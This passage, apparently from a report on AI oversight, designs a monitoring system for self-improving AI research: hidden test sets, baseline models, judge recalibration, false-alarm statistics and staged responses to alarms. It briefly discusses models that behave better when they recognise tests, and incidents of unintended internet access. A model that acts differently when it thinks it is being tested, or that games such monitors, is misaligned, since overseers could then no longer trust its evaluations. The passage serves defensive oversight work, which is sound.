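None of this makes monitoring useless. With existing methods, a developer could run the following system:

1. Keep a fixed set of test items based on real work, and hide some of them from everyone who trains models.
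2. Keep several old models, and run them on the same items alongside each new model, with the same tools and instructions.
3. Keep a set of transcripts that people have scored, and have the current judge rescore some of them every day.
4. Set a limit on false alarms before looking at any results.
5. Write down who will do what when an alarm sounds.

The old models serve as a baseline for comparison, like the untreated lake, and together with the scored transcripts they narrow down the cause of a change.

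| Judge's scores on the fixed transcripts | Old models' results | New model's results | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Changed | Changed | The judge |
| Steady | Changed | Changed | The tools, instructions or test setup |
| Steady | Steady | Changed | The new model |
| Steady | Steady | Steady, but more flags in real use | Different tasks, or a model that behaves better in tests |

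Keeping old models also lets a developer replace a test that has become too easy or too familiar. If the developer has kept eight models, it can run a new test on all of them and immediately have a consistent history of eight comparable points. That history still covers only eight self-improvement cycles, however many items each model answers.

A developer that compares five measures at each of four releases a year makes 20 comparisons. To keep the yearly chance of any false alarm at 5%, it must limit the chance in each comparison to 0.25%, which puts the alarm threshold at about 2.8 standard errors. With 20,000 test items per model, the developer would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in misbehaviour from 1% to 1.4%. It should also decide in advance how large a rise is worth acting on, because a big enough test will detect differences too small to matter.

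The same five measures can run continuously on real work. At 10,000 sessions a day, a limit of one false alarm a year across all five requires each monitor to have an average run length of about 18 million sessions between false alarms. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% would take roughly 4,300 sessions, or about ten hours. Following Li's advice, the developer would choose enough scored transcripts to detect a change in the judge at least as quickly, and add a guard window for cases where detecting that change takes longer.

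Fixed measures can still miss an unexpected kind of change. On three real data sets, including one from an AI note-taker in clinical use, Zhou and colleagues found that adaptive monitors, which keep revising what they test for, detected changes faster than fixed monitors at the same false alarm level. Adding one adaptive monitor to the five fixed ones would be sensible.

The developer should also check that the alarms work as intended. Şenol gives a formula for bounding the false alarm rate. If *n* unchanged streams produce no alarm, the 95% upper limit on that rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). With 12 such streams the limit is about 22%, and bringing it below 5% takes 59. Logs from the old models could supply these streams.

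Checking the hit rate requires known cases. After the four incidents with a misconfigured simulation, Anthropic searched its transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts the search flagged. The review found all four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is encouraging, but a detector that catches only 47% of such cases would still find all four 5% of the time. Planting a few dozen more cases would give a much better estimate of the hit rate.

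Narayanan and Nagaraj suggest responding in two stages. A moderate deviation triggers a human review while the agent keeps working. The agent stops if the deviation reaches 1.5 times the threshold, or if the review is still unfinished after a set number of days. In automated research, this would let a developer check most alarms without interrupting the agent's work. OpenAI took stronger measures after its July incident. Besides the two-week pause, it held back certain larger training runs for longer, and restarted a major one on August 28 after introducing new safety and security requirements. However, it made those decisions during a crisis, and a rule written in advance would let staff act on the first night.

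The rule should also apply to apparent improvements. If misbehaviour falls while models recognise more of the tests as tests, the developer should not relax any safeguard because of that fall. It could first give the same tasks to two groups of copies, tell one group that the work is real and the other that it is a test, and compare their behaviour.
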